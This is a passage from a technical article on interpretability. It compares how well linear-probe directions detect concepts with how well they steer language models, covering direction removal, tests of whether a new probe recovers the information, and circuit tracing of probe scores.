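Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction that was best or nearly best for detection had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

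The sentiment results depended more on the setup. At the same setting of λ, the probe's direction steered 76% to 100% as strongly as the difference of means when the probe was fitted on longer extracts than the steering prompts, but 22% to 54% as strongly when both used the same short texts. The general pattern still held in a sweep over ten depths, where the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

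A third concept, "unknown", separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Steering towards "unknown" raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points, so a steering test without that control would overstate the concept direction's effect.

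In their main experiments, Sadeghi and Becker took every direction from the last token's activation and steered the model from the last token of the prompt onwards. They fitted directions to averaged activations only to compare detection scores, so their results don't measure how well those directions steer the model.

### PoolBench's small steering effects

*PoolBench* did steer with mean-pooled directions. Agarwal added each concept's difference of means at a range of strengths, using ten prompts per concept and pooling rule. A fine-tuned BERT classifier then counted the tokens in the output that expressed the concept. The steering effect is

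(count with steering − count without steering) / total output tokens

For most concepts, the average change across the three models was within 0.05 of zero, or fewer than five tokens gained or lost per hundred. The clearest gains were for narrative, planning and bureaucratic language.

Depression is the closest of the 17 concepts to a topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean-pooled direction detected it with an AUROC of 1.000 but had a steering effect of 0.0037. The last-token direction had an AUROC of 0.998 and an effect of −0.075, so steering towards depression produced less of it. The first-token direction had an effect of −0.049 with an AUROC of 0.50, so effects of this size evidently arise even from a direction that can't detect the concept.

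Agarwal attributes the gap between detection and steering to a fundamental limit of the representations. Sadeghi and Becker's finding can't explain the gap, because the *PoolBench* directions were already differences of means. One simpler possibility is that, because the positive and negative examples of depression came from two separate Reddit datasets, the direction distinguishes the datasets. Such a direction would detect the label perfectly, but there would be no reason to expect it to make the model write about depression.

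The choice of layer may also have weakened steering. Agarwal steered Llama at its last layer, where a change can directly alter the next-token probabilities but no later layer can process it. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep of Llama, the steering effect for truthfulness fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, although the AUROC barely changed (0.946 and 0.937). For sentiment, the effect rose from 0.300 to 1.135, so steering at late layers isn't always weak.

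A failed steering test is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects of steering varied greatly between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended.

### Removing one direction may not remove the information

Removing one direction can't test whether a model needs the information a probe finds there, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains with an example. Suppose a model stores a label y twice, so that the activation is (y, y), and the probe uses only the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe and the model can both still use the second number.

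Jiang found the same problem in trained models. On a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removing the probe direction lowered the models' accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe fitted to the altered activations did as well as the old one. Removing one direction can also have little effect on a model that does use the information. In a pretrained Mamba model, which has a different architecture from a transformer, it lowered accuracy by 0.02% on a task of determining whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The model lost almost all its accuracy when he repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction until no linear probe beat chance.

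This repeated removal reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

How much one projection removes depends on how the researcher fitted the probe. In the style example, projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves the class averages about 0.62 apart. Projecting out the difference of means makes them equal, so every weighted sum of the remaining numbers has the same average in both classes. For a mean-pooled probe, this holds only for the passage vectors. Differences that cancel out when averaged over a passage can remain at individual tokens, where the model could still use them.

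Later layers can also write the removed component back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projected one direction out at all 80 layers of a model. The number of responses that derailed fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) removed a direction that distinguished repeated from non-repeated items, which lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290. Removing a control direction, fitted to shuffled labels, had little effect.

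A direction can matter to the model even if the features most aligned with it matter little. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, projecting out the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. Removing the 16 sparse-autoencoder features most aligned with the direction flipped 6.8%, and removing 16 features chosen for their effect on both the probe and the answers flipped 12.1%.

### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

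Circuit tracing identifies which computations inside the model produce a given number, usually the score of the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead traced the score of a linear probe. They replaced the feed-forward parts of the model with transcoders, networks that imitate those parts using features, only a few of which are active at once. They then followed each feature's contribution through the layers to the probe score, and separately to the next token.

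The study's probes covered toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models. The table shows the effect of removing different sets of features from Gemma-2-2B for two of these concepts.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
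| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits encode a concept and generate the output. The last row complicates this conclusion, since removing the shared features lowered both probe scores the most and often changed the next token too. The clean result for toxicity in the second row also follows partly from how the features were chosen, because that set leaves out every feature in the next token's graph. A concept that doesn't affect the next token could still influence later text. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness hardly changed even the probe score.

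The traces are more useful for showing what a probe responds to. Two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs, largely accounted for the toxicity score. The most informative sentiment feature was active in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative texts, so it probably detected the type of text. A similar trace for the medicine probe could show how much of its score comes from features for words like "patient" and how much from features that combine several sentences. The trace's accuracy would depend on the transcoder, which can merge or miss features.

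### Tests on topic directions

Researchers have steered models towards topics, but apparently not with the direction of a topic probe trained on averaged activations. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It fitted topic models, including a version of latent Dirichlet allocation, to counts of active sparse-autoencoder features instead of words. Each topic is then a set of weights on features, which the researchers used to build a steering vector. They report effective steering without a loss of text quality. A labelled probe's direction might work less well, because their method discovered topics without labels, after a language model had filtered out features irrelevant to topic.

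*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) steered with activation differences such as "love" minus "hate", computed from sentences containing each word. It counted steering as successful if the output contained the target word and did not become repetitive. Steering succeeded at 20% to 40% of layers on average. An output can meet this criterion by using the word "love" once, which is a much weaker result than a passage about love.

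There seems to be no published removal test for topic probes of this kind. *LEACE* (2023) ran one for parts of speech. Erasing linear information about them from language models' activations made next-word predictions much worse, while erasing a random subspace had little or no effect. A researcher could erase information about whether a text is medical in the same way, then measure the prediction error on medical and other passages. If the model uses that information, erasing it should make the model less likely to continue "They were worried about the rising" with "temperature" after a page about a hospital ward.

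Erasing a topic may also erase information about individual words, because "patient" and "dose" are themselves evidence of medicine. Predictions could then get worse because that information is missing, even if the model never used the topic itself. Erasing the distinction between two arbitrary groups of words that are as common as the medical ones would be a fairer control than erasing random directions.

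### When a detector needs causal evidence

A detector doesn't have to use the same information as the model. For sorting an archive, it makes no difference whether removing the probe direction would change what the model writes.

The evidence needed to say that a model is "thinking about" medicine depends on what the phrase means. If it means only that the activations contain information about medicine, accurate prediction is enough, provided the probe isn't responding to a confound. If it means that this information affects what the model writes, researchers have to test that by changing the activations. Successful steering is evidence that the direction can affect the output, but a large change to the activations may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. To test whether the model normally depends on the information, researchers have to remove it, check that a new probe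 can't recover it, and see whether the output changes.

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher has to intervene on the model as it produces that answer. Suppose a model declines to recommend a dose of a drug, and the medicine probe gives the conversation a high score. The score alone doesn't show that the model declined because it recognised a medical question. If the model still declines after the researcher erases the medical information from its activations, that explanation is probably wrong.
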